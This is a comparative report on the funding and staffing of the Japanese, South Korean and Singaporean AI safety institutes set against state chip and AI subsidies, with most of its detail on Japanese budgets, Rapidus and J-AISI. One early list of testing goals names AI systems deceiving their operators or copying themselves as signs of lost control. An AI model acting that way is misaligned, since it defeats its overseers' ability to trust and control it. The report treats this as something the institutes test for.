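# AI safety institutes and chip and AI subsidies in Japan, South Korea and Singapore: budgets and staff compared

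## What the institutes and subsidies are, and how to compare their money

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests AI systems for risks and writes guidance on them, usually without any power to regulate. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each run one. The three governments spend far more on chip factories, computing power for training AI models, and AI development than on the institutes. It is hard to say how many times more, because the same pair of budgets can give a ratio of 20 to 1 or 2,000 to 1, depending on which years and kinds of money are counted.

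### The institutes and their network

The model for AI safety institutes is British. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million (about $125 million). According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the taskforce was renamed in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November. The institute launched on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. By then the United States and Singapore had agreed to work with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced its own institute the same month.

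The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave two main reasons for a state to do this work. Most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret national security knowledge, which only governments can use.

Testing is still the centre of the job. An evaluation, in the field's vocabulary, puts a model through a set of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The British plan listed four things to look for:

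- abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon
- harm to society, such as manipulation or biased answers
- weak safeguards
- signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

Besides testing, institutes write guidance, help draft technical standards and work with their counterparts abroad. The Asian institutes do some of each. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have jointly tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) leak data during routine work. Japan's institute publishes a guide to red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points), and its staff help run the international standards committee on AI.

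The institutes have no power to block the release of an AI system. The British institute's founding paper ruled out certifying any system as safe and left all release decisions to others. Araujo and colleagues consider the lack of regulatory power an advantage on the whole, because it keeps an institute small, expert and out of political fights. They also report complaints that institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and that closeness to the companies may compromise their impartiality. A body without inspectors, licensing staff or enforcement lawyers will be cheap compared with almost anything else a government does about AI, which explains some of the gap between spending on safety and spending on industry.

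The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) dates from February 2024. Its secretariat is inside IPA, the government's information technology agency, now called the Innovation Platform Agency in English (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026, slides). On 22 May 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute (NTU Singapore, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute. *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* (김, 2026) is an interview with its director from shortly before the institute's second anniversary. All three institutes answer in some way to a ministry or agency that also promotes the digital industry.

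The institutes are also meant to promote the AI industry. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists the competitiveness of Korean AI companies among its aims, alongside the evaluation of risks. J-AISI likewise aims both to address risks and to drive innovation. So "safety money" in these countries also serves industry, and an institute may spend it on a company guidebook or on a test of a dangerous capability.

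Japan, South Korea and Singapore all belong to a network formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other seven members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own body, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

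Opinions differ on how much the network still does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical survey of AI governance from April, describes it as frayed because the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing. Three months later, the members met in Seoul and finished their first guidance on good practice in evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents this guidance as a complement to an American government publication. The network is evidently still active, though shared guidance is much easier to agree on than shared tests. The difference matters for a small institute because joint tests let it draw on work that it could not pay for alone.

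### Why governments pay for chips and computing power

Governments officially justify chip subsidies mostly as a way to secure supply. The Government of Japan (2024) called next-generation chips a core material for digitalisation and decarbonisation, indispensable to generative AI and self-driving cars, and said that securing their supply was a pressing global issue. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects economic data, treats concentrated chip production as a structural weakness and suggests spreading it over more places. Governments also respond to one another's subsidies. According to the OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies*, subsidies have grown considerably relative to chipmakers' revenue since at least 2020, and support has risen in most of the regions it tracks.

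Governments fund computing power for similar reasons, but on a shorter timescale. Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation. A government that buys them can lend them to universities and start-ups, which then depend less on foreign cloud companies.

A chip factory costs a lot to build and equip before it earns anything. The OECD ranks front-end manufacturing, in which the factory builds the circuits onto a disc of silicon, as the most capital-intensive step in making a chip. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, wants to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips, which are among the most advanced. Kyodo News (2025) reported that the company expected to invest 7 trillion yen ($45 billion) in total, after an earlier estimate of roughly 5 trillion yen ($32 billion) to prepare for mass production. Manufacturing should begin in the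 second half of fiscal 2027, and the company hopes to sell shares to the public around fiscal 2031. Few private investors will wait that long for a newcomer to prove itself, so the state provides funding.

Company plans can be even larger. Semiconductor Engineering's *Annual Global IC Fabs And Facilities Report* puts the possible total for the Korean memory maker SK hynix's cluster of plants at Yongin at 600 trillion won (about $407 billion). This is the company's own investment, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of public budgets, though headlines about "national" chip plans often add company investment and subsidies together.

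### The forms of public money

A billion yen of support can mean quite different things for the taxpayer, depending on the form it takes.

| Form | What the government does | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays the recipient outright | Normally nothing |
| Share purchase | Buys part of a company | Dividends or the sale price, which may be more or less than it paid |
| Loan | Lends money for a fixed time | The sum plus interest, unless the borrower fails |
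| Guarantee | Promises to repay a lender if the borrower cannot | Often a fee; it pays out only if the borrower fails |
| Tax credit | Lets a company subtract part of its investment from its tax bill | Nothing; the cost appears as lost revenue, not as spending |

An institute that tests models is funded by grants or by part of its host's regular budget, since it has nothing to sell and no profit from which to repay a loan. Chip companies receive several of these forms of support at once. In June 2026, Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reported a new government share purchase of 150 billion yen ($960 million), which raised the state's investment in the company to 250 billion yen ($1.6 billion). It listed planned subsidies of 631.5 billion yen ($4.0 billion) separately. Some support isn't cash. TrendForce describes a plan to give Rapidus state-funded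 factory buildings and equipment in exchange for shares.

When money is approved matters as much as what form it takes. An initial budget, which a parliament passes for the start of a fiscal year, carries a body's regular funding. A supplementary budget adds money during the year and may not be repeated. A multi-year framework, which is looser than either, is a total that a government announces for several years ahead. It often mixes grants, share purchases, loans and guarantees, as Japan's 10 trillion yen ($64 billion) framework for chips and AI does. Such a total authorises no payment by itself. The Rapidus plan that TrendForce describes comes to 2.9 trillion yen ($18.6 billion), but the government still has to put each year's portion into a budget proposal and get it through the Diet, Japan's parliament.

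Each sum therefore passes through stages. A minister announces it, parliament budgets it, an agency awards it to a named recipient, and the recipient receives and spends it. The sum can shrink or be delayed by a year at each stage, so a figure is of little use unless its stage is given.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The safety and industrial figures in a ratio should come from the same year and the same kind of budget. Japan's and Singapore's fiscal years run from April to March and South Korea's from January to December, so the three countries' 2026 fiscal years overlap by nine months, which is close enough. If the industrial figure includes supplementary budget money, the safety figure must include it too.

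Grants are best compared with other grants. Share purchases and loans can be listed beside them on a separate line, but adding a guarantee to a grant at face value overstates what the industry received. In Japan, IPA both houses J-AISI and buys the state's shares in Rapidus, so its total budget would be a poor measure of spending on safety.

Comparing institutes across countries requires an exchange rate, but a ratio within one country doesn't, because the currency cancels out. Using a single rate per currency for all years keeps exchange-rate swings from looking like changes in policy. Recent conversions by Argus Media and Semiconductor Engineering imply about 156 yen and 1,474 won to the US dollar. For Singapore, Araujo and colleagues' figures imply about 1.35 Singapore dollars. That rate is from 2024 at the latest, so dollar equivalents for Singapore are a little rougher than the others.

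The same table in Araujo and colleagues' study shows why the rules are necessary. It lists £100 million until 2030 for the British institute, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the American one, and $37 million of setup funding from 2022 for Singapore's. The British sum as listed is more than twelve times the American one, but spread over six or seven years it comes to about twice as much per year. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, Singapore's money is a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars that has funded the Digital Trust Centre since October 2022, more than a year and a half before the centre became a safety institute. The grant also covers a centre whose work includes other research on digital trust.

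Staff numbers also need careful comparison. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 30 people at J-AISI in March 2026, including part-timers, compared with about 60 at the American institute, 60 at the EU AI Office and 200 at the British institute. Thirty people working half-time would equal fifteen full-time staff, so part-timers should be noted wherever a source mentions them. The EU office is also a regulator, and many of its staff do work that J-AISI doesn't do.

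Secondees, people on loan from another ministry, agency or company, are often still paid by their home employer. An institute with many secondees can therefore have a large staff and a small budget, and dividing the budget by the headcount then understates the cost per person.

A hypothetical country shows why the rules matter. Its safety institute gets $10 million a year, and its government has announced $20 billion for chips and AI over ten years, half in grants and half in loans and guarantees. If the industrial money is spread evenly, it comes to $2 billion a year, or 200 times the institute's budget. Counting only the grants, it is $1 billion a year, or 100 times the budget. Dividing the full ten-year total by the institute's annual budget would exaggerate the ratio to 2,000 to 1. Comparing ten years of institute funding, $100 million, with one year of industrial support would understate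 it at 20 to 1.

Even the corrected figure assumes that governments spend a framework's money evenly, which they rarely do. Factories need most of their money while they are being built and equipped. Where a budget for a single year exists, it is better evidence than a tenth of the announced total.

*AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) compares two lines in the South Korean science ministry's draft budget for 2027. AI performance and infrastructure would get 6.149 trillion won ($4.2 billion), and AI safety and trust 27.4 billion won ($19 million), a ratio of 224 to 1. The two figures match in ministry, year and budget stage, but the safety line covers a whole policy field, including work on deepfakes and ethics assessments, and not just the Korean institute.

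## Budget records: Japan's support for chips and AI

Japan paid for its first large chip subsidies out of supplementary budgets. When Japan launched its 10 trillion yen framework in November 2024, Verdict reported that the subsidies up to then totalled around 4 trillion yen ($26 billion). Yoji Muto, then industry minister, said the framework would be separate from this money, so a full count of Japanese support has to include both. Double counting is hard to avoid because the same companies and programmes received money both before and after that date.

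### TSMC and the early chip funds

The largest early recipient was TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by others. Asia Business Daily's *Japan to Provide Additional 500 Billion Yen Support to Rapidus* put the support for its two plants in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, at about 1.2 trillion yen ($7.7 billion). 辰巳 (2025), a handout that the opposition lawmaker Kotaro Tatsumi prepared for a parliamentary committee using data from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), gives a more exact maximum of 1.208 trillion yen. METI approved at most 476 billion yen ($3.1 billion) for the first plant in June 2022, according to its review of chip policy, *半導体政策の動向* (2025). That leaves up to 732 billion yen ($4.7 billion) for the second.

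METI funded factories like these from four supplementary budgets: 617.0 billion yen in fiscal 2021, 450.0 billion in 2022, 632.2 billion in 2023 and 471.4 billion in 2024. The total is about 2.2 trillion yen ($14 billion). By June 2025 the ministry had approved six factory plans, for memory chips and logic chips, which do calculations.

The first three of those budgets total 1.7 trillion yen, less than half of the 4 trillion. Most of the rest went into two other funds, one for research on chips and communications and one for projects the government considers important to economic security. 辰巳 counted 5.8 trillion yen ($37 billion) of state money going into the three funds from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2025. Only the last deposit, about 160 billion yen, came from an initial budget. Subtracting that deposit and the 1.5 trillion yen from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, which belongs to the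 new framework, leaves about 4.1 trillion yen. This is close to Verdict's figure, which suggests that both cover the same money.

### What the 10 trillion yen consists of

The cabinet approved the framework on 22 November 2024 as part of an economic package, according to *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI policies. It runs to fiscal 2030. METI's outline of the bill that put it into law, *情報処理の促進に関する法律及び特別会計に関する法律の一部を改正する法律案の概要*, splits the total into two parts:

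- about 6 trillion yen ($38 billion) for subsidies and commissioned work
- at least 4 trillion yen ($26 billion) for financial support

In commissioned work, the state pays a company to do research on its behalf. For the company, this is much like a grant, except that the state may own what the company builds with the money.

The financial support consists mainly of share purchases and debt guarantees. The bill assigned both to IPA, the agency that also houses J-AISI. IPA may invest cash, buildings or equipment in a chipmaker that METI selects, and it may guarantee the company's loans and bonds. It may also guarantee the debts of companies that install large servers for AI. Since the guarantees may cost nothing, the government could count the full 10 trillion yen as used while taxpayers pay far less.

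Shigeru Ishiba, the prime minister who announced the framework, hoped that the aid would generate more than 50 trillion yen ($321 billion) of public and private investment over ten years, according to SCMP's *Japan pledges fresh US$65 billion for chips, AI to help narrow gap*. That total includes the public money, so if the government's share stays at 10 trillion yen, companies would have to invest about four yen for every yen of public money. The 50 trillion yen also covers a longer period than the framework, and no budget commits the government to it.

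Japan has budgeted only about a third of the 10 trillion yen so far. METI's list of programmes under the framework, *AI・半導体産業基盤強化フレームにおける各予算事業について* (2026), begins with the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The chip and AI lines since then add up to roughly the following.

| Budget | Chips and AI, billion yen | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary | about 1,521 | 9.8 |
| Fiscal 2025 initial | 332.8 | 2.1 |
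| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | about 262 | 1.7 |
| Fiscal 2026 initial | 1,239.0 | 7.9 |
| Total | about 3,355 | 21.5 |

The first row is the least certain. It combines 471.4 billion yen for chip factories with 1.05 trillion yen that the OECD entry describes as funding for next-generation chips and quantum computing, so some of the total may be for quantum computers. The entry also labels these sums "FY2025", but METI's review places the factory money in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget.

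Share purchases account for 250 billion yen ($1.6 billion) of the total. Subsidies and commissioned work make up nearly all the rest, so budgets through fiscal 2026 have used about half of the 6 trillion yen. The 4 trillion yen of financial support has barely begun.

### The account that pays for it

METI's initial budget for fiscal 2026 includes 1.239 trillion yen ($7.9 billion) for chips and AI, up from 332.8 billion yen ($2.1 billion) the year before. The ministry left the amount blank in its August 2025 request. The figure emerged only in December, as Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget* reported.

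Much of this increase comes from a change in when the money is approved, although the OECD entry describes it as a near-quadrupling of support. In the winter of 2024–25, the supplementary and initial budgets together gave about 1.85 trillion yen ($11.9 billion) to chips and AI. A year later, the two budgets gave about 1.5 trillion yen ($9.6 billion), roughly a fifth less. Adding the 100.4 billion yen for quantum computers in the later supplementary budget doesn't close the gap. More of the support is now regular funding, which makes it easier for companies to plan around.

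The table below shows the main lines, taken from METI's *経済産業省関係 令和８年度当初予算案の概要* (2025) and Japan's Ministry of Finance's *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025).

| Programme | Fiscal 2025, billion yen | Fiscal 2026, billion yen |
|---|---|---|
| Research on next-generation chips and communications | 161.7 | 673.8 |
| AI models for robots and other machines | 0 | 387.3 |
| Money for IPA to buy shares in chipmakers | 100.0 | 150.0 |
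| Other items and transfers | 71.1 | 27.9 |
| Total | 332.8 | 1,239.0 |

The first programme is called "post-5G", after the successor to today's mobile networks, but its largest recipient is a chip company. According to METI, the programme has two parts, one for communication systems, including AI models, and one for designing and making advanced chips. The state pays the money into a fund at NEDO, its research and development agency for energy and industrial technology, and NEDO commissions companies, research institutes and universities to do the work.

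The post-5G money can also fund AI models, so the 387.3 billion yen ($2.5 billion) in the second row is only part of what METI spends on them. That row is for "multimodal" foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and text. METI wants to use them as a base for "physical AI", meaning AI that operates robots and other machines.

The fiscal 2026 total of 1.239 trillion yen includes 150 billion yen for shares and about 20 billion yen in transfers to other government accounts. The remaining amount, about 1.07 trillion yen ($6.9 billion), is for subsidies, grants and commissioned work. This is the best Japanese figure for that year to compare with a safety institute's ordinary annual funding. The full total is suitable for comparisons that include state investment.

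The money comes from an unusual place. Japan keeps some public spending in special accounts, which have their own income and sit outside the general budget. One of these is for energy measures, and in fiscal 2025 the government opened a separate set of books within it for advanced chips and AI. In fiscal 2026 this account has three sources of income, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance:

- 787.2 billion yen ($5.0 billion) from new bonds for chips and AI
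- 394.0 billion yen ($2.5 billion) from another part of the energy account
- 57.8 billion yen ($370 million) from the state's investment account

The new bonds are "bridging" bonds, which let the state spend now and repay later from a source of income it has already named. That source is mainly the investment account, which holds stakes in state-backed companies and is expected to receive 350.8 billion yen ($2.2 billion) in dividends in fiscal 2026. The bill also allows METI to use unspent money that its older funds return to the treasury. Money approved before 2024 could then be counted again as part of the framework, so the sum of the old 4 trillion yen and the new 10 trillion yen is best treated as an upper limit.

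Ishiba and Muto promised to finance the plan without raising taxes or issuing deficit bonds. The bridging bonds technically keep that promise because they have a designated source of repayment, but they are still government debt. The government could also have spent the dividends from state companies on something else.

The money for AI models comes from a different source. METI marks the whole 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026 as "GX" (green transformation) and lists the robot AI programme among those it funds with climate transition bonds, which the government plans to repay with future income from carbon pricing. In fiscal 2025, 179.7 billion yen ($1.2 billion) of the 332.8 billion yen was also GX money, according to METI's *令和８年度 経済産業省関係 概算要求等概要*. Adding Japan's published climate investment to its published AI investment can therefore count the same money twice.

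METI's outline of the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, *経済産業省関係 令和７年度補正予算案の概要* (2025), puts AI and chips under a heading worth 1.16 trillion yen ($7.5 billion), which also covers minerals, space, energy security, disaster recovery and a world exposition. The items clearly for chips and computing come to about 262 billion yen ($1.7 billion): 153.7 billion for the post-5G programme, 98.8 billion for chip design and manufacturing, and 9.3 billion for data centres outside the big cities. Adding these to the initial budget gives almost exactly the 1.5 trillion yen that the Ministry of Finance reports for the two budgets combined.

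### The cross-government AI budget

A second official total covers AI spending across all ministries but leaves out most chip spending. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* gives 502.7 billion yen ($3.2 billion) for fiscal 2026, compared with 196.9 billion yen ($1.3 billion) for fiscal 2025. It divides the 2026 figure into four parts.

| Purpose | Fiscal 2026, billion yen | Million dollars |
|---|---|---|
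| Building AI | 455.9 | 2,922 |
| Using AI | 43.8 | 281 |
| Adapting society and work to AI | 1.9 | 12 |
| Making AI trustworthy | 1.1 | 7 |

METI's 387.3 billion yen for AI models is included in both METI's 1.239 trillion yen and the 502.7 billion yen total, and makes up 77% of the latter. Counting it once brings the combined figure to about 1.354 trillion yen ($8.7 billion), rather than the 1.74 trillion yen obtained by adding the two totals. A 3 billion yen METI project on energy-saving AI chips may also be in both totals.

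The overlap also affects the growth figures, because nearly all the visible growth in Japan's AI budget comes from one new METI programme for robot AI. Without it, the other AI projects total 115.4 billion yen ($740 million), less than the previous year's 196.9 billion yen. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the Cabinet Office included additions to multi-year funds in the earlier one.

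The smallest of the four parts is closest to the work of a safety institute. It includes about 800 million yen ($5 million) for research by the education and science ministry into making generative AI transparent and reliable, and about 100 million yen ($640,000) for studies under Japan's new AI law. In the same document and year, the government budgets roughly 400 times as much for building AI as for this part. But the Cabinet Office leaves out programmes when it can't separate their AI spending from the rest, and J-AISI isn't among the projects it names, so this ratio shouldn't be used in place of one based on the institute's own funding.

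The defence ministry's research on AI for unmanned combat vehicles costs about 6.8 billion yen ($44 million), six times the whole trustworthiness budget. The Cabinet Office files this research under "using AI".

### Adding up the support for Rapidus

Published totals for Rapidus range from 920 billion yen to 2.9 trillion yen. They come from different dates, and only some include shares.

The lowest figure dates from April 2024, when METI had just approved up to 590 billion yen ($3.8 billion), mostly for the company's factory at Chitose in Hokkaido, for lithography machines and for sending engineers to its American partner IBM. That brought the total to about 920 billion yen ($5.9 billion). This total is part of the 4 trillion yen voted before the framework, although the OECD entry lists it among the framework's main awards. Subtracting all of the company's support from the 10 trillion yen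 would therefore understate how much is left for others.

Two years later, METI approved another 631.5 billion yen, with 514.1 billion yen for forming circuits on the silicon and 117.4 billion yen for assembling the finished chips. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) gave the new cumulative total as up to 2.454 trillion yen ($15.7 billion). Digital Today reported 2.35 trillion yen for the same decision and counted 250 billion yen of shares separately. The totals differ by about 100 billion yen, the size of the government's first share purchase. Jiji's total evidently includes that purchase but not the second one, of 150 billion yen, which METI announced in June 2026.

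| What is added | Billion yen | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Research support approved before April 2026 | about 1,722 | about 1,722 |
| Research support for fiscal 2026 | 631.5 | 2,354 |
| First share purchase, fiscal 2025 | 100 | 2,454 |
| Second share purchase, June 2026 | 150 | 2,604 |
| Subsidies planned for fiscal 2027 | about 300 | about 2,900 |

The last row comes from Argus Media and brings the sum to 2.9 trillion yen ($18.6 billion), which matches the planned total that TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Adding ¥1 Trillion in Rapidus Support as It Targets FY2030* (2025) described in November. About 2.6 trillion yen ($16.7 billion) of the plan has now been approved, most of it as research support.

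If all 631.5 billion yen of that research support for fiscal 2026 comes out of METI's post-5G programme, Rapidus will receive about 94% of the programme's allocation for that year. The total excludes some indirect help. NEDO is also giving about 76 billion yen ($490 million) to Fujitsu and IBM Japan to develop AI chips, which the government hopes Rapidus will make. Rapidus has few customers so far, which is one reason to subsidise the design of chips it could manufacture.

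NEDO owns the Chitose factory and its equipment, because Rapidus built them as commissioned research, and leases them to the company. The original terms required Rapidus to buy them by fiscal 2027, but the planned swap of the factory for shares would remove that obligation. TrendForce values the buildings and equipment at several hundred billion yen. Adding that amount to the 2.9 trillion yen would count the factory twice, since the state already paid for it through the research support. Under the swap, taxpayers would give up a cash payment and take on more of the company's risk.

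In return, the state gets a good deal of control over Rapidus. The first share purchase was meant to give it slightly more voting rights than the largest private shareholder. The state also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto important decisions, and Rapidus needs government approval for technical partnerships with other companies.

Public money won't cover all of Rapidus's needs, so the company is seeking about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) in private share capital and more than 2 trillion yen ($12.8 billion) in other private financing. The 2025 law lets IPA guarantee debts of this kind. If IPA guarantees them on a large scale, the state's exposure to Rapidus could grow by far more than its spending, and little of that increase would appear in the annual chip budget.

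### Requests for fiscal 2027

METI made its request for the year starting in April 2027 at the end of August 2026. The total is 7.7859 trillion yen ($50 billion). In the previous round, METI received 5.27 trillion yen ($34 billion) from the initial and supplementary budgets together. The amount for AI and chips is less clear:

- Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* gave 1.4342 trillion yen ($9.2 billion) for physical AI, chip production and other purposes, based on the ministry's plan shortly before it made the request.
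- Newsweek Japan's *経産省、ラピダスに財投からの追加出資と税制優遇措置を要求 量産開始視野に*, carrying a Reuters report on the request itself, gave about 1.4 trillion yen for AI, chips and robots.
- The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, gave 2 trillion yen ($12.8 billion) for the same three fields.

The reports also differ on the size of the larger category that contains this money, a new investment quota without a spending ceiling. Jiji put it at 4.525 trillion yen and Bloomberg at 6.31 trillion yen. Bloomberg seems to have defined the category more broadly, perhaps by including money from special accounts, though none of the reports explains the difference. Two news agencies reported the 1.4 trillion yen figure, so it is the safer one to use until the government publishes its draft budget.

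The initial budget for fiscal 2026 and the supplementary budget before it together provided about 1.5 trillion yen for chips and AI. A request for 1.4 trillion yen would keep support roughly level, while a request for 2 trillion yen would raise it by a third.

Comparing the request with the fiscal 2026 initial budget alone would be misleading because the government is changing how it budgets. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to end the reliance on supplementary budgets, and METI has put costs into its initial request that it would once have left for later in the year. A June 2026 plan from the Prime Minister's Office, *「日本列島を、強く豊かに。」*, restricts supplementary budgets to urgent needs and promises multi-year funding for investment. It also relaxes a rule that generally limits payments into government funds to three years' worth of money. If the cabinet still adds chip money in a supplementary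 budget for fiscal 2026, that money will need to be added to the 1.239 trillion yen for that year.

METI has asked for a further 150 billion yen ($960 million) to buy Rapidus shares, which would raise the state's investment to 400 billion yen ($2.6 billion). Added to the 2.9 trillion yen plan, the purchase would bring support for the company to about 3.05 trillion yen ($19.6 billion). This time the money would come from the Fiscal Investment and Loan Program, which the Japanese state uses for loans and investments that it expects to earn a return. METI argues that a return is more likely now that mass production is close. Because the program is separate from METI's ordinary budget, a later drop in the budget line for shares might not mean that the state had stopped buying them. METI has also requested relief from the taxes Rapidus would owe when it takes over the Chitose factory.

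The largest figures in circulation come from the same June plan, which aims for more than 370 trillion yen ($2.4 trillion) of public and private investment by 2040, including 80 trillion yen ($513 billion) for physical AI and chips. Yu (2026), in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*, gives 101.6 trillion yen ($651 billion) for AI and chips, probably by grouping the plan's fields differently. These are investment goals, like Ishiba's 50 trillion yen, and are a poor guide to what the state itself will pay in any given year.

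### What the state has paid out

There is much less evidence on actual payments than on budgets. In the clearest case, METI says the government has already bought 250 billion yen of Rapidus shares through IPA. Most other figures are allocations or maximum awards.

The best indication of subsidy spending is the balance of the three chip funds in 辰巳's handout, which stood at 3.384 trillion yen ($22 billion) in fiscal 2023. By then the state had allotted them about 4.1 trillion yen. If all of that had reached the funds, only about 700 billion yen ($4.5 billion), or a sixth, had left them. The low share doesn't show that projects had failed, because the largest deposit, 1.9 trillion yen, came from that year's supplementary budget, and the funds are meant to spread payments over the years of construction.

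The estimate is now old, and the factories have used far more money since, but the money still moves in the same way. When METI pays a year's post-5G allocation into NEDO's fund, the money leaves the ministry's budget, even if no company has received any of it yet. The government's closed accounts for fiscal 2026 could therefore show hundreds of billions of yen as spent while much of it was still in NEDO's fund.

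## Budget records: the Japan AI Safety Institute's money and staff

J-AISI gets its money through IPA, which also buys the state's shares in Rapidus with far larger sums. It received 380 million yen ($2.4 million) from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and 8.8 billion yen ($56 million) from the one for fiscal 2025. The second sum is 23 times the first, but part of it pays for robot research at another institute. Neither budget included commitments for later years.

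### From 380 million to 8.8 billion yen

Both figures appear in Japan's Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April plan for strengthening the institute. The 380 million yen evidently paid for a project that METI had outlined in January 2025, with three tasks:

- building links with institutes abroad
- surveying AI safety policy, tools and rules, mainly in other countries
- drawing general evaluation methods out of work in fields such as healthcare, infrastructure and disaster response

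J-AISI was to hire companies through an open call to help with all three. The same programme paid for other AI safety projects, including one to test a Japanese medical language model. J-AISI advised these projects and could use their results in its guides, but it did not receive their funding.

METI scheduled the work from January 2025 to March 2026, so the 380 million yen had to last about fifteen months. Divided among the institute's roughly 30 people, it comes to about 12 million yen ($79,000) each, which would barely cover salaries even before paying any contractors. IPA and other employers were probably paying many of the staff out of their own budgets. If so, J-AISI cost the state more than 380 million yen, but how much more is unknown.

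Japan's Cabinet Office first received the 8.8 billion yen and scheduled its transfer to METI for 30 January 2026, according to its *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. METI then passes the money to IPA as an operating grant, which normally covers a public agency's running costs. This grant is funded from a supplementary budget, so its form is little indication of whether the funding will continue.

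METI again planned about fifteen months of work, from January 2026 to March 2027. Spread evenly, the 8.8 billion yen comes to about 7 billion yen ($45 million) a year. Some of the budget may remain unspent when the projects end.

### What the 8.8 billion yen buys

The Cabinet Office lists four main uses for the money:

- methods for checking that AI output in Japanese is safe, which J-AISI will offer to companies
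- a safety guide for AI agents and a tool for checking them
- research, guidelines and standards for robots that work alongside people
- a study of how to test frontier models (the most advanced ones), agents and physical AI before their release

The third item goes to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large state research institute. J-AISI commissions the work from AIST and uses the results.

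The Cabinet Office's general description of the funding mentions a dedicated testbed (a controlled environment for trying out AI systems) and computing power. The fourth item is more modest. It pays for a study to prepare for a testbed, so J-AISI could have only a plan for one by March 2027.

The Japanese Cabinet Office's budget sheets for the November 2025 economic package (Cabinet Office, 2025) list strengthening J-AISI and the robot work as separate projects. METI wrote a plan for each.

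The plan for the first project, METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), sets these targets for March 2027:

- one guide to developing and using the latest AI systems, such as agents
- one tool for assessing the risks specific to those systems
- three public datasets for training and testing AI
- one public program for running evaluations
- a design for a scheme to certify AI systems

The datasets and the program will form a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. METI wants them to cover general safety problems such as bias and leaked information, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and fields such as healthcare and law. METI has private contractors do much of the work, including the survey of agent security, the tool, the datasets, the evaluation program and the study of certification. J-AISI mainly sets the requirements, manages the contracts and turns the results into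 guidance.

METI divides the second project, on robots, between J-AISI and AIST. J-AISI's half pays for working groups in which companies try out safety evaluations. The test cases include a robot that takes orders and serves customers in a café, and a small, remotely supervised self-driving vehicle on public roads. This half also pays for updates to the government's AI guidelines for business and contact with institutes abroad, which are part of J-AISI's ordinary work.

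The AIST half is closer to laboratory research. METI expects AIST to develop ways of evaluating AI that handles several kinds of input or controls a machine, and to try them on four products or services by March 2027. Two of these will help people in daily life and two will be robots that work with people. AIST must also produce a guideline on AI agents and support proposals for international standards. It will pass on part of the money by commissioning some of the work from universities, companies and other research institutes.

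METI's plans don't give an amount for either project, and the Cabinet Office gives only the 8.8 billion yen total. AIST's share therefore can't be calculated from these documents, and 8.8 billion yen is best read as an upper limit on what J-AISI controls. If AIST received half, for example, J-AISI would have 4.4 billion yen ($28 million), still almost twelve times its earlier funding.

J-AISI must spend much of the money outside the institute. Even if it doubled its staff to 60, the 8.8 billion yen would come to about 147 million yen ($940,000) per person. The new funding mainly expands the work J-AISI can commission, and it needs the extra staff partly to manage that work.

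### Staff numbers and targets

J-AISI's staff hardly changed while its budget rose. The government's first basic plan for AI, which the cabinet approved on 23 December 2025, called for the institute to double its staff immediately. The institute then had roughly 30 people, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

| Date or target | People | Basis |
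|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | roughly 30 | Report on the draft basic plan |
| Early 2026 | 31 | Includes people who also work for IPA or RIKEN |
| March 2026 | about 30 | Full-time and part-time staff |
| Fiscal 2026 | 60 | Target |
| By fiscal 2028 | 100 | Target |
| No date | 200 | Prime minister's instruction |

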